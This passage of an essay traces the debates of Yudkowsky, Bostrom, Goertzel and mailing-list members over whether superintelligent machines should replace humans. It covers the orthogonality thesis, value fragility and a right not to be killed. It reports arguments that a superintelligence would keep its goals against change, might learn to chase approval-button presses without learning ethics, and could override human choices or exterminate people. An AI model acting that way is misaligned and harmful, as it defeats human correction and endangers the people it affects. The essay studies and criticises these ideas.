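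Friendly AI did not at first replace the old theory. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, wrote that in 2001 it was still a contingency plan for the "unlikely event" that life turned out to be meaningless. This fits the January 2001 message, which says only that additional effort *could* be necessary. The fallback let him admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 per cent, without ever having to stop. He still meant to start programming once the institute had enough money. Looking back, he thought he should have stopped and reconsidered everything, since he had just given up the assumption that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous.

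The final break came after 2002, and Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, traced it to a science-fiction story he was trying to write. The story involved a device that made certain outcomes happen without thinking or evolving. He already had two examples of things that produce improbable results, human intelligence and natural selection, and he generalised from these and the device to an "optimization process", anything that steers the future into a narrow region of what is possible. A machine of this kind has a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function that ranks the outcomes. The same machine with a different utility function will steer the future somewhere else.

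He now saw that his 1997 design would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". So far as the design made sense at all, the AI would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. Its only goal was to prepare for a further goal that it was supposed to derive through logic, which it would never have managed to do.

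A reader called Roko commented that not every mind is an optimization process, and gave his own as an example. Yudkowsky agreed that humans fit that description poorly, much as Bostrom had agreed about RatioBot. The objection gives reason to doubt that every mind has a neat, separate list of values, but it doesn't support the hope that intelligence alone will supply good ones.

By then Yudkowsky had accepted Bostrom's view that someone has to put the motives into the machine, and he still feared that they would probably put in the wrong ones. He and Bostrom later wrote a chapter together, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which ends with the problem of making sure that AIs more intelligent than humans use their intelligence "for good rather than ill".

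### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) stated the general principle behind RatioBot in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence could therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. For example, a very unintelligent system may not be able to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

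The thesis means that intelligence does not guarantee good motives. Yudkowsky had been relying on such a guarantee in 1998. But the thesis is about what is possible, so it does not imply that intelligent machines will have bad goals, or that engineers could easily give them good ones.

Yudkowsky had also predicted that a superintelligence would replace whatever goals its programmers gave it. Bostrom thought it would normally have a reason to keep them, because an agent judges a change to its goals by its current goals. If it wants X, it can see that X is less likely to happen if it makes itself want Y instead. So a superintelligence should generally try to keep its goals, whether it is friendly or only wants to count sand. There are exceptions to this too, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

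David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and still not be moved to act on any of them. Bostrom's argument did not depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might even be so alien that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

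Moral realists, who think there are objective moral truths, can reply that Hume was wrong and that a fully rational mind would act on those truths. On this view, a mind that really understood why torture is wrong would have a motive not to torture, and a mind that understood and didn't care would be defective, like one that believed a contradiction. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains except those on Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, which seems right.

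Bostrom answered that the man may be irrational but need not be unintelligent. He could plan brilliantly, and move all his painful appointments to Tuesdays. Similarly, a machine could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to understand moral truth fully. So the realist may be right about fully rational minds, but people who defer to a superintelligence also need to know that it is fully rational, and they could not learn this from the fact that it plans better than any human.

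Human goals are too complicated for programmers to write out in full, so a superintelligence would have to learn them. Learning what to aim for is a kind of reasoning about what to aim for, so a realist might hope that it would supply the missing faculty. Ethics could get in that way, but the designers would have to give the machine a standard for telling whether it had learned the right goals. If they told it to learn what makes people press a button marked "approve", it might become very good at predicting button presses without learning any ethics.

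*Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, a recent essay responding to Carlsmith, takes the realist's side on rationality. It grants that the orthogonality thesis may well be true of intelligence in the thin sense of raw optimizing power, but denies that it holds for rationality. It argues that a sufficiently complex computation, one that really models itself and the world and has a perspective of its own, brings values and reasons into existence by its nature. This may be right, and a being with a perspective presumably has things that matter to it, but human lives need not be among them. People have perspectives too, and Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that some very intelligent people are very wicked.

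## The human claim to survive

Several subscribers thought that even if the machines were wiser, kinder and happier than people, this would not settle whether humans should make way for them. They argued that people may look after themselves, and that there are things nobody may do to others even for the sake of a better world.

### Hughes and the Borg

In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 4 December 1998, Paul Hughes said he would no more give up his life for a higher intelligence than he would expect a mentally disabled child to die so that he could evolve. He was claiming for himself only what he would grant to someone weaker. Anyone who thinks humans should die for the Powers has to explain why the same reasoning would not require the child to die for Hughes.

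Hughes did want to become more intelligent, but "only as a transformation of my ego rather than a deletion of it". He asked whether Yudkowsky would prefer a higher intelligence that grew within people to one that came from outside. Yudkowsky said it made no difference to him: "What matters is that the intelligence exist."

On 6 December Hughes tried to show that it did make a difference, using the Borg from *Star Trek*, part-machine beings who absorb other species into a single collective mind. As Hughes described them, they have technology far ahead of ours and want to speed up their evolution towards a Singularity, which they call "Perfection". He asked what Yudkowsky would do if they arrived that day. Hughes said he would resist, and hope to grow on his own terms into something like an Organian or Q, two other immensely powerful beings in the series.

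The example shows that a mind can be far more advanced than ours without being worth joining. Yudkowsky could have answered that he had promised to defer to an ethical superintelligence, not to any mind with sufficiently advanced technology. But a human might find it hard to tell whether a much more advanced mind was ethical.

Hughes thought that both paths might have an infinite payoff, so he chose the one that kept his own awareness, which he was surest of. Expected value doesn't support this choice, because any nonzero chance of an infinite payoff has infinite expected value, which makes the two paths equal. He could have argued more simply that if assimilation ends the person, he would not be there to receive the payoff.

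In January 1999 another subscriber compared such fears to reptilian minds' dread of being dominated by mammalian ones. People have both layers in their brains and are glad of the newer one. Chris Wolcomb, in a reply that Billy Brown quoted the next day, said that he did not object to growing into a more comprehensive mind, but that many enthusiasts seemed proud that the Singularity might simply erase him. The comparison with reptiles does not answer this objection, because a lizard eaten by a mammal also becomes part of a larger animal but does not survive.

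### Evolution's goal

Yudkowsky usually replied that the wish to survive is evolution's goal, not a reason. In March 2000 den Otter, the subscriber who most openly put his own survival first in these arguments, turned this reply against him. He said that Yudkowsky's desire to end all human suffering was an evolved "monkey hangup" too, since altruism began as another survival strategy. If an evolved origin discredits the wish to survive, it also discredits compassion and curiosity, two of the main reasons anyone has for wanting a superintelligence. Yudkowsky had said that he was altruistic because selfishness made even less sense. He may have been right, but the origin of the two motives doesn't settle which is better justified.

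The reply's biology is also doubtful. Natural selection favours genes that get copied, and it does little to keep bodies alive after they have raised their young. A transhumanist who wants to leave his genes behind and live for ten thousand years in a computer is hardly under their control.

### Martyrdom

On 7 December 1998 Bostrom told Yudkowsky that even if it were slightly immoral to give extra weight to human survival, people should do it anyway, "simply because we want to survive". He thought it was too much to ask people to engineer their own "martyrdom" in cold blood, and said he "would not vote for that policy".

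Taken literally, this is a weak defence, since a thief also wants what he takes. But Bostrom didn't need to concede that survival was immoral. Most people think morality lets them give their own lives some extra weight. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is a hero because nobody could have demanded it, and the soldier next to him who doesn't has done nothing wrong. "Martyrdom" is also too kind a word for what Yudkowsky was prepared to do, because someone who launches a machine that he expects to kill everyone gives up the lives of six billion other people as well as his own.

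The philosopher Bernard Williams later imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the universe would be better off without us. He thought the question would then be which side one was on, and that choosing the human side was not shameful.

Loyalty has limits, though. Glen Finney, another subscriber, brought up a Michael Moorcock story in which a hero summoned to defend mankind discovers that the humans are the monsters and their enemies are far more humane. It would be wrong to help humans exterminate peaceful machines. Machines could also be loyal to their own kind. Den Otter wrote that in a war between the two, each side would be defending its interests and "they'll *both* be right".

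That may be true once both people and the machines exist. But while people are still deciding whether to build the machines, refusing to build one that would kill them harms no machine, because none exists.

### The charge of speciesism

In November 1999 Robin Hanson sent the list the opening of a short story that Bruce Sterling had written for *Nature*. The story is set in 2380, when an anthropologist announces, after a ten-year search, that no human beings are left. Life goes on without them, and the laboratory could clone as many *Homo sapiens* as anybody wanted. Hal Finney found this refreshing, because he cared whether our descendants carry on our culture, not our genes. He accused the list of "a form of chauvinism" for siding with the humans in any imagined war with machines "without asking which group is more deserving morally". Sandberg replied, "Let's break free of speciesism! Mindkind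 unite!"

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous in the 1970s by comparing our treatment of animals to racism. He argued for giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. This principle is a good reason not to mistreat a machine that can suffer, but it doesn't allow machines to kill people, who also have an interest in staying alive. It also doesn't allow a more deserving group to wipe out a less deserving one, which few people would accept between nations.

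Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is the best-known person reported to have made the charge. He is said to have called Elon Musk a "specieist" at Musk's birthday party. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times article, describes a three-day party in Napa Valley in July 2015, and the newspaper interviewed two of the guests. *The control key* (2023), by Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, places the quarrel at the 2013 party.

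Musk told the story under oath on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. He testified that OpenAI exists "because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'", according to Roytburg (2026) in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* reports that he also testified that Page had thought it would be "fine" for AI to wipe out humanity so long as AI itself survived. Musk was not a neutral witness, since he had a lawsuit to win, and he was recalling what a former friend had said more than a decade earlier. Page's general view is better documented. In a passage that Slashdot excerpts from the *Wall Street Journal*, *Life 3.0* describes him arguing passionately that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong,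 which someone could believe without thinking extermination would be fine.

If Page did say what Musk remembers, he was giving no weight to several billion human lives, which is a worse failure of equal consideration than anything Musk reportedly said. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* summarises Isaacson's account, in which Musk argued that AI might replace humans entirely unless people built in safeguards. When Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence, Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light that should not go out. If consciousness makes humans precious, it makes conscious machines precious too, so Musk's argument isn't speciesist, but it also gives no reason to prefer humans to those machines. His headline remark that he liked humanity is closer to what Page was complaining about. But people like their own families too,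 and that is a prejudice only if it leads them to wrong other families.

Much depends on what someone wants to preserve about humans. A person who valued human DNA should be satisfied with Sterling's clones, even if the machines had murdered everyone alive to make room for them, but would have no reason to care about an upload of his own grandmother, which contains no DNA. A person who valued existing people would object to the murders and want to protect the grandmother, but would not mind Sterling's future if everybody in it had changed willingly. This second view does not depend on species, so the charge does not apply to it. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky counted human-level AIs, group minds and genetically engineered geniuses as "us".

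Eric Watt Forste did not know whether the pattern in his synapses could be "neatly extricated from my genetics and metabolism", and thought that an upload might have to simulate those too. If so, he has a reason to care about his genes, but only because they are part of him, not because he puts his species first.

Valuing existing people has drawbacks. Once digital persons exist, they have the same claim to survive as humans, so nobody may switch them off for being inconvenient. This view also gives no reason to object if the last generation of humans dies out peacefully and childless, so anyone who wants humanity to continue needs another argument. And it gives no weight to beings, however splendid, who would exist only if somebody built them. A critic can call this a bias towards those who already exist, and perhaps it is, but failing to create a being does not wrong that being.

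### A moral insurance policy

Bostrom's next argument was meant to persuade even someone who felt no loyalty to humans. He admitted that a few people who refused to upload might waste resources, but he thought the universe had enough for everyone and that sparing them would be "a wise moral insurance policy". If human life turned out to have great value, and people had allowed a selfish superintelligence to destroy it, he argued, the result would be "hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did".

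In his exchange with den Otter, Yudkowsky used figures of about 10^56 particles for the solar system and 10^67 for the galaxy. By those figures, the successors would give up only a hundred-billionth of the galaxy if they left people the whole solar system.

Let everything the successors could do with the galaxy be worth 1, and assume that its value is spread evenly over the matter, so that the premium is 10^-11. Let H be the value of humanity's survival if human awareness is a good thing, which Yudkowsky thought 40 per cent likely. If it isn't, suppose for now that survival is worth nothing. Sparing humanity is then worth the premium if

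0.4 × H > 10^-11

So H has to be more than 2.5 × 10^-11, or about one forty-billionth of everything the successors would do. If H is one millionth, the expected benefit is 4 × 10^-7, which is 40,000 times the premium. Yudkowsky assumed that something has value when he gave his 40 per cent, but allowing for doubt about that reduces the expected benefit and the premium by the same proportion.

A Cosmist would say that even a one-millionth share for humans is far too large. If worth depends on bits processed, as de Garis sometimes suggested, six billion brains are worth very little compared with a galaxy of artilects, and the artilects would do more with even that small share than people would. Bostrom's argument is for someone who gives some credence to the idea that killing people is gravely wrong, whatever the killers could do with the space.

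It is also possible that human awareness is bad. Suppose the other 60 per cent is the chance that humanity's survival is as harmful as it would otherwise be good. The expected value of sparing people is then 0.4H − 0.6H, or −0.2H, and the policy loses. But sparing people is reversible and killing them isn't. Suppose that people could live for a billion years and a superintelligence needed a thousand to find out whether this was good. Waiting would then cost at most a millionth of the harm, and the sum becomes

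0.4H − 0.6H × 10^-6 ≈ 0.4H

The insurance argument strongly favors waiting, but it protects people only until the superintelligence has judged whether human life is bad. If the superintelligence did find that it was, the argument would give no further reason to spare them. Anyone who thinks it would still be wrong to kill people has to appeal to their right to decide about their own lives.

### Room for the stay-at-homes

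In January 2001, Fehlinger warned that outsiders would find Singularitarians cold-blooded. Samantha Atkins saw nothing cold-blooded in working towards a humanity that transcends itself, especially if everyone else left the "stay-at-homes" free to live as they liked. Her one condition was that the stay-at-homes could not stop people who saw things differently. The day before, Stross had also accepted coexistence as long as it involved no coercion.

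Those who want to stay keep the solar system, and everyone else gets the other 99.999999999 per cent of the galaxy. This bargain is attractive, and it addresses the worry that a small group could block a far better future.

They would still need some way to keep it. Forste intended to hold on to a niche in the new economy "whether or not I can make a transcendent leap", and relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary, for example, still does well to leave him the typing. But the principle does not guarantee the weaker party a living wage. Horses could still pull things after farmers bought tractors, but their work was worth less than their feed. The principle also assumes that the stronger party will trade for what it wants instead of taking it.

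Atkins was counting on the machines' goodwill. In May 2001 she wrote that valuing other sentient beings "grows out of intelligence". John Marlow replied by listing creatures from bacterium and cockroach up to monkey and human, and observed that people value a creature less the further it is below them. He wondered where an AI would draw the line.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, proposed putting a superintelligence in charge as a guardian. This "Sysop Mind", named after the system operator of a computer network, would offer everyone the chance to upload and grow while preventing them from harming one another. He admitted that this might sound constricting but doubted that it would feel that way.

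Den Otter asked how list members would react if a government proposed to give everybody a chip that corrected harmful behaviour. He thought most would be furious, and he did not see why greater intelligence should make the same coercion acceptable. He also asked, "Who monitors the Sysop?" The comparison with the chip is a little unfair, because the police already prevent people from harming one another and few list members wanted to abolish them. But if the Sysop abused its power, nobody could replace it the way voters can replace a government that abuses its police.

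### Consent for everyone

Atkins's rule lets people veto what happens to them but not what others do to themselves. This works well for uploading, which people can do one at a time, but not for launching a superintelligence, because the result would affect everybody and could kill them.

Wolcomb had raised this problem in January 1999, when he proposed an "Anti-Singularity Party". He admitted that the party would restrict other people's freedom to build AIs, but he saw no difference between that and their forcing him to "be assimilated or weeded out". Sandberg sympathised, but thought that using force to stop others from using force was a "notoriously tricky subject". He preferred that people enhance themselves until they could resist absorption.

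The difference in the size of the risk favours Wolcomb. People impose small risks on one another whenever they drive, without asking for pedestrians' consent. But stopping someone who is about to take a serious chance of killing everyone looks more like self-defence than tyranny. Still, people die during the delay, and some of them would gladly have taken the risk.

Unanimous consent is impossible to get, because small children can't consent and some adults would refuse. Yudkowsky remarked in 1998 that if everybody's intelligence had to rise together, "the Amish will go kicking and screaming". Even if only one person in a million had refused, that would have been 6,000 people at the time.

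A launch might be justified if people would agree to it once they understood their situation. In March 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving, and said this was why he wasn't being "picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept". If he was right, a launch that gave everyone an even chance of surviving would be like risky surgery on a dying patient. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient who would presumably consent, but not on a conscious one who refuses, and most people were able to answer for themselves. Den Otter, for one, rejected Yudkowsky's assessment and wanted to move to Mars. Wolcomb insisted that the future was for "all of us" to shape, "not just extropians" and their friends.

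Den Otter demanded much more than a say. If objective morality required him to die, he wrote, it could "kiss my ass", and a rational person would delay the Singularity "at (almost?) any cost until he can transcend himself". He would accept no Power, human or machine, except himself. Yudkowsky praised him as the only person consistent enough to admit that his objection to AIs becoming Powers applied to other people too. This consistency clears him of prejudice against machines, but it makes his rule useless to anyone else. If everybody followed it, six billion people would each block all the others, and nobody would ever transcend. If one person did transcend, the rest could expect little mercy, since den Otter thought altruism became "utterly redundant" for a being that could "safely eliminate all competition".

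A claim that everyone can make at once has to be more modest, such as a claim not to be killed. It lets a few people object to a future that puts their lives at risk, more strongly as the risk grows, but not block a better future that would leave them in peace. Even this claim can't be absolute. If a thousand people refused a one-in-a-million risk that would save six billion others from near-certain death, it would be hard to blame whoever overrode them. Yudkowsky was proposing nearly the reverse. A few programmers would take an unknown and possibly very large risk on behalf of six billion people, hardly any of whom had heard of it.

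## What would make a successor worth having

A right not to be killed protects people who already exist, but it doesn't help anyone decide which minds should fill the rest of the galaxy, or whether a future reached without killing people would be good. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a general AI called Novamente and often posted to SL4, took up those questions in two long essays.

### Which values would last

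In *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel (2002) wrote that he wanted AIs to value human beings highly. He did not want to share the Earth with machines that felt about people as most people feel about sheep or ants, let alone "instances of Microsoft Word". But he wasn't sure that AIs would value us. A machine as far above us as we are above bacteria might easily create creatures of human complexity, and he could not see why it would treasure those that already existed.

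He decided to bet on very general values. He pointed out that nearly every culture values human life, but most Americans accept capital punishment and people in many other countries consider it barbaric. He expected an AI's specific moral rules to vary even more. He also believed that minds naturally put their most abstract concepts at the top, and that a machine repeatedly rewriting its own code would be more likely to keep those concepts.

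Goertzel therefore wanted to wire in values that a program can measure mathematically, such as creating new patterns, knowing many different ones and preserving those that have proved useful. He called these values "Easy". The "Hard" ones included protecting life and making other beings happy. Nobody can wire those into a newborn AI, because it has no concept of life or happiness yet. Its teachers would have to give it pleasure whenever it was around happy people, and hope that it learned to value making others happy.

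He thought the Hard values had "at least a prayer of survival" as the machine redesigned itself, and that a narrower rule like "be good to humans" was less likely to survive. By his ranking, the values most likely to last were those least concerned with people. He saw the danger in this, and wrote that an AI might become superhuman at mathematics and astronomy without learning to tell whether a person was happy.

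Yudkowsky's design for Friendly AI made kindness to humans the top goal, which every other goal served. In *Novamente goal system*, a message to SL4 in March 2002, Goertzel objected that the AI might make a small mistake while modifying itself, become slightly worse at judging what was friendly, and then use that worse judgment to guide the next modification. In January 2001, he had written in *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather* that the first AIs able to reproduce without human help would probably want friendly offspring, but he doubted that the 99th generation still would. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of passing the value on intact, it would have about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^99) of surviving 99 handovers.

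On 3 May 2002, Yudkowsky replied on the list that a Friendly AI would be a mind whose choices kept it on course, and that it was wrong to picture it as a complicated system that drifts. If he was right, the 99 per cent should rise with each generation, because a smarter machine that cares about being friendly will look for its mistakes and correct them. But Goertzel's example was a mistake in the faculty the machine would use to find mistakes, so the machine couldn't discover it by checking itself.

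Goertzel suggested keeping the AI in constant contact with friendly people, since people who talk to one another often tend to keep meaning the same things by their words. That would help while the AI still took its ideas from humans.

Three days later, in *Ben's _Thoughts on AI Morality_*, Yudkowsky also denied that goals tend toward the most abstract level. Psychologists have found that people think most easily in middle-sized categories, such as "chair" rather than "furniture" or "rocking chair", and he thought goals usually centre on categories of that size. Friendliness might be one of them, if not for humans then for a suitably designed AI. This is a decent reply to Goertzel's claim about what comes naturally to minds, but like much of that claim, it rests on evidence about human minds. Goertzel admitted that until researchers had moderately intelligent machines to experiment on, it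 was "anybody's guess" which values would last.

### Joy, growth and choice

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) turned from the question of which values would last to the question of which should last. He used "transcension" to mean any technological change deep enough to alter the nature of mind, however slowly it happened.

Goertzel began with the idea of maximizing happiness, but worried that the best way to do this might be a "universal orgasm", a single wave of bliss with no thought and no separate people. To rule this out, he added growth, which he defined as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe, and called the result Joyous Growth. This principle was bad for humans, since we are not especially happy and take up matter that a better mind could use, and Goertzel said we were "basically begging to be transcended". So he added choice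 and called the new principle Voluntary Joyous Growth.

An AI that followed it would have to weigh the three against one another. In the simplest version, it would rank futures by a weighted sum:

Score = a × happiness + b × growth + c × choice

How safe this leaves people depends on c. Suppose a superintelligence could produce 100 points of extra happiness and growth from the matter that humanity uses, but would lose 10 points of choice by overriding everyone's wish to stay alive. Taking the matter gives the higher total. Raising c until the choice is worth 200 points protects humanity only until the superintelligence finds a use for the matter worth more than that. When two beings want incompatible things, Goertzel's rule was to side with the one whose choice would lead to more happiness and growth overall, so a human would lose every dispute with a superintelligence over who should have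 the Sun.

He did write that the principle would not favour extinguishing beings without their permission, and that human choices would be "figured into the equation". But other factors could still outweigh those choices. He considered putting choice first and using happiness and growth only to settle the remaining conflicts, which would have protected people much better. He rejected this because everyone might then retire permanently to a private video game, unhappy and learning nothing. That would be a waste, but it doesn't seem that it would wrong anyone.

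Goertzel's three values did not include human survival. He did not know whether it was best, in general, for humanity to survive, though he had "a very strong personal bias" in favour of it and said he would never act against his own species. In the essay he imagines a "Tao of Speciecide", in which a species recognises that its time has come and gracefully ends itself. He immediately added that he was being "intentionally outrageous", to balance what he saw as too much talk of preserving humans. He also required that the species want to end itself, but only its individual members can want anything, and if most of them chose to die, the rest would need protection from the majority.

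Yudkowsky wanted to preserve humans as they are less than what is humane, by which he meant what people wish they were. Goertzel reasonably objected that most people believe in God and think this is one of the better things about them, so a humane AI might have to believe in God too. He considered such belief harmful and felt a duty to keep it out of the machines. Defining "humane" as what wiser people would wish they were could address this objection, but it would require a standard of wisdom. However, Goertzel also needed a standard to set a, b and c. He cheerfully admitted that his principle, with its emphasis on choice, progress and pleasure, sounded a lot like modern America.

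Rafal Smigrodzki, another SL4 subscriber, had tried to avoid choosing a standard with the rule "Find rules that will be accepted." Goertzel pointed out that people accept bad rules out of ignorance, and added the condition that the people accepting them should keep growing in knowledge and self-awareness. Even with that condition, a superintelligence might find it easier to create a trillion minds that accept its rules than to find rules that existing minds accept.

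Goertzel hoped that minds would tend towards the values he held. He thought joy, growth and choice were "attractors" for minds in general, meaning patterns that a changing system tends to settle into from many different starting points, and that a modest amount of compassion would follow from them. Compassion evolves in a small tribe because members who look after one another are more likely to survive. But he noticed that the same pressure hardly exists in a large society of strangers, and it would be weaker still between humans and a machine that didn't need them.

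Goertzel also took up a suggestion Jef Albright made on SL4, that a philosophy of growth is in tune with the universe because the universe itself grows. Friendly AI seemed to him to go against nature, where the old gives way to the new. Later that year Bostrom, who was not writing about Goertzel, gave the best answer to this sort of reasoning. If a plague killed every mammal, he argued, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody should conclude that the outcome was good.

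### A society with nobody in it

That remark comes from Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He was attacking the belief that evolution will go on producing better things because it has led from microbes to minds. Suppose life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began. Any observers would still live on one of the remaining planets and find a long record of progress behind them. The record is therefore poor evidence that progress was likely, and even if it was likely, it could stop.

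Bostrom imagined a world of uploads who compete for work. One of them stops doing arithmetic because she can buy it more cheaply from a specialist. Later she hires a module to put her thoughts into words, and eventually another to make her decisions. Uploads who insist on doing these things themselves lose business to those who don't. Eventually there may be no complete minds left, just enormous combinations of modules, each very good at its job. Such a combination might be no more conscious than a multinational corporation is apart from its employees, and it would contain no people. Bostrom called the result "an uninhabited society", which could be richer and cleverer than any before it but have nobody to enjoy it. He had no objection to machines replacing biological humans, as long as the machines were conscious and their welfare mattered.

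In another version the workers stay conscious but have no fun. Humour, friendship, sport and art helped our ancestors to survive, but they may not help an upload. Endless drudgery to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure" may be the most profitable activity.

Uploads would face this pressure because they can copy themselves. If one upload and its copies doubled in number every day, they would outnumber the human population of 2004 in 33 days. The economy could not grow that fast, so wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of running a mind, and a mind that spent time on a hobby would not earn enough to keep running. People today avoid this partly because they take years to grow up and don't want as many children as they could have.

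Bostrom doubted that jokes and poetry would survive as a way for uploads to show off their abilities, since an auditor could inspect those abilities directly, just as a bank would rather see a borrower's accounts than his Rolex.

The pressure need not be strong if it lasts. Suppose minds who take time off increase their wealth by 9 per cent each period, and minds who never do increase theirs by 10 per cent. If the two groups start with equal shares, the first will own about 1 per cent of the total after 500 periods. Its members will still be vastly richer than when they started, so they may not mind if their property is safe. Bostrom doubted that it would be safe, and he also objected that the workaholics would have used up most of the universe's resources on nothing worth having.

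His remedy was what he called a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, which could tax outsourcing and subsidize people who enjoy themselves. A single country couldn't do this for long, because less scrupulous rivals would outgrow it. He saw no strong reason to believe that the bleak scenarios wouldn't happen, though he didn't claim that they would.

Subscribers to SL4 had already been arguing over whether natural selection would apply to superintelligences. In January 2004, Perry Metzger answered someone who thought intelligence would overtake natural selection. He said that companies and investment strategies evolve without genes, and that he expected minds to keep competing for limited resources however cleverly they designed themselves.

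Bostrom told SL4 about his paper when he finished it, and the discussion that followed was largely about whether consciousness is a handicap. Michael Wilson argued on 1 October 2004 that it is. He thought subjective experience results from the brain's poor view of its own workings, and that a perfectly rational reasoner with full access to its own mind would always beat one built like us. Jeff Medina had objected that blind people have no competitive advantage over sighted people, and that nobody yet knew whether consciousness could be removed from a sufficiently intelligent mind. Wilson answered that perfect reasoners would be more aware of their own thinking than humans are, and would lack only the muddle that people experience as a self.

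Wilson may have been right that our introspection is poor, but that doesn't mean experience consists of the poor parts. Medina's comparison doesn't settle the matter either, because sight provides both information and experience, and a camera can provide the information alone. Evolution did produce conscious animals, which suggests that consciousness was useful to them or was a by-product of something that was. This doesn't answer Bostrom's worry, since the most efficient design for neurons may not be the most efficient for a computer that can copy and swap its parts.

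Wilson wanted to keep consciousness even if it made minds less efficient. Another subscriber, Sebastian Hagen, was less attached to it. He wanted to do whatever had "objective moral relevance", though he didn't know what that was, and thought that turning himself into an all-work-and-no-fun mind might be one of the first things he did after uploading. He asked what right anyone had to call a society worthless when they couldn't understand it. Wilson asked what human life consists of, if not things like love, games and friendship. He also saw no hurry, because once competition was under control, being less efficient "just means that things take longer".

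Wilson feared that people might give up consciousness through a series of reasonable improvements, and asked whether there was a likely path of self-improvement "from me to a paperclip optimiser". Yudkowsky had recently proposed an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Wilson worried that the wiser versions of people inside the calculation might lose something precious along the way and not report the loss, because they would no longer care about it. He also condemned building an AI to see what happened, writing that "Goertzel-style (attempted) experimental recklessness remains unforgivable". Goertzel, however, had proposed to experiment on primitive AIs first. Whether that is reckless depends on how quickly a primitive AI could advance, and in 2002 Goertzel had thought a very fast change plausible.

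### The fragility of value

By January 2009, Yudkowsky had put these worries into a general argument. In *Value is Fragile* he wrote that the future will hold "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it come, reliably and in detail, from human morals and "metamorals", the standards by which people criticize and revise their own morals. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Human values have many different parts.
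2. Intelligence alone does not produce them (this is the orthogonality thesis).
3. A future that lacks just one of the important parts may be worth nothing, even if it has all the others.
4. So a successor that nobody designed to have human values would probably create a future worth almost nothing.

Goertzel's weighted sum shows what is distinctive about the third premise. In a sum, enough growth can make up for having no happiness at all, so the uninhabited society could score very well. If worth behaves more like a product, a zero for any one factor makes the total zero. Yudkowsky compared it to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does not get you nine-tenths of the way to your friend.

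The conclusion that an undesigned AI would be "probably worthless" depends on how many values are essential and whether they tend to occur together. Suppose the AI has an even chance of ending up with each essential value, independently of the rest. It would get them all one time in eight if there are three, but only about one time in a thousand if there are ten. These odds would be much too low if any mind that developed sympathy was also likely to develop a sense of humour.

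The paperclip maker is the easiest case. It may be brilliant, but it fills space with paperclips, and almost everyone agrees that this would be a terrible waste. Goertzel's principle gives the same result, because a trillion identical paperclips contain hardly any more pattern than one. The case is less clear if the machine is conscious and adores paperclips. Its life would then be happy, though very narrow, and anyone who counts happiness wherever it occurs would have to give that life some value. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that this stereotype explains much of people's confidence that a future run by unaligned AIs would have very little value. The claim is based partly on a Twitter poll, which is weak evidence, but real AIs could certainly have more interesting tastes.

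The case for Bostrom's unconscious civilisation is much stronger than the case for the paperclips, because the civilisation makes discoveries, builds things and solves problems that nobody has thought of yet. Yudkowsky thought that a universe with no one to witness it "might as well not be", though he admitted that consciousness confused him and that he wasn't sure such a civilisation was possible. Medina had said in the SL4 thread that things that aren't sentient can also matter to sentient beings. People do want to protect the Grand Canyon for its own sake, but I doubt anyone would choose an empty world over a populated one because it had better scenery.

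People are more evenly divided over a mind that finds the most wonderful experience possible and replays it endlessly. Yudkowsky thought that such a mind could have nearly every human value and lack only boredom, and that the result would still be worthless. His *In Praise of Boredom*, from the same month, lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three values whose loss would be worst.

Some critics answered that any intelligent machine will get bored, because a machine that never tries anything new never finds better ways to reach its goals. This is true only while the machine is still looking for better ways. A gambler with 1,000 slot machines and a trillion turns should spend some turns finding the machine that pays best, then play that one for nearly all the rest. A mind that explores only to reach its goals will likewise stop when it has found what it wants, whereas people go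 on wanting something new.

Someone who thinks that only happiness matters will reject Yudkowsky's verdict altogether. The mind doesn't remember earlier replays, so each one is as good as the first, and a trillion are a trillion times as good. This view is consistent. Most people would still feel that something had gone badly wrong, as Goertzel did about his universal orgasm, but the fragility argument relies on that feeling and can't prove it correct.

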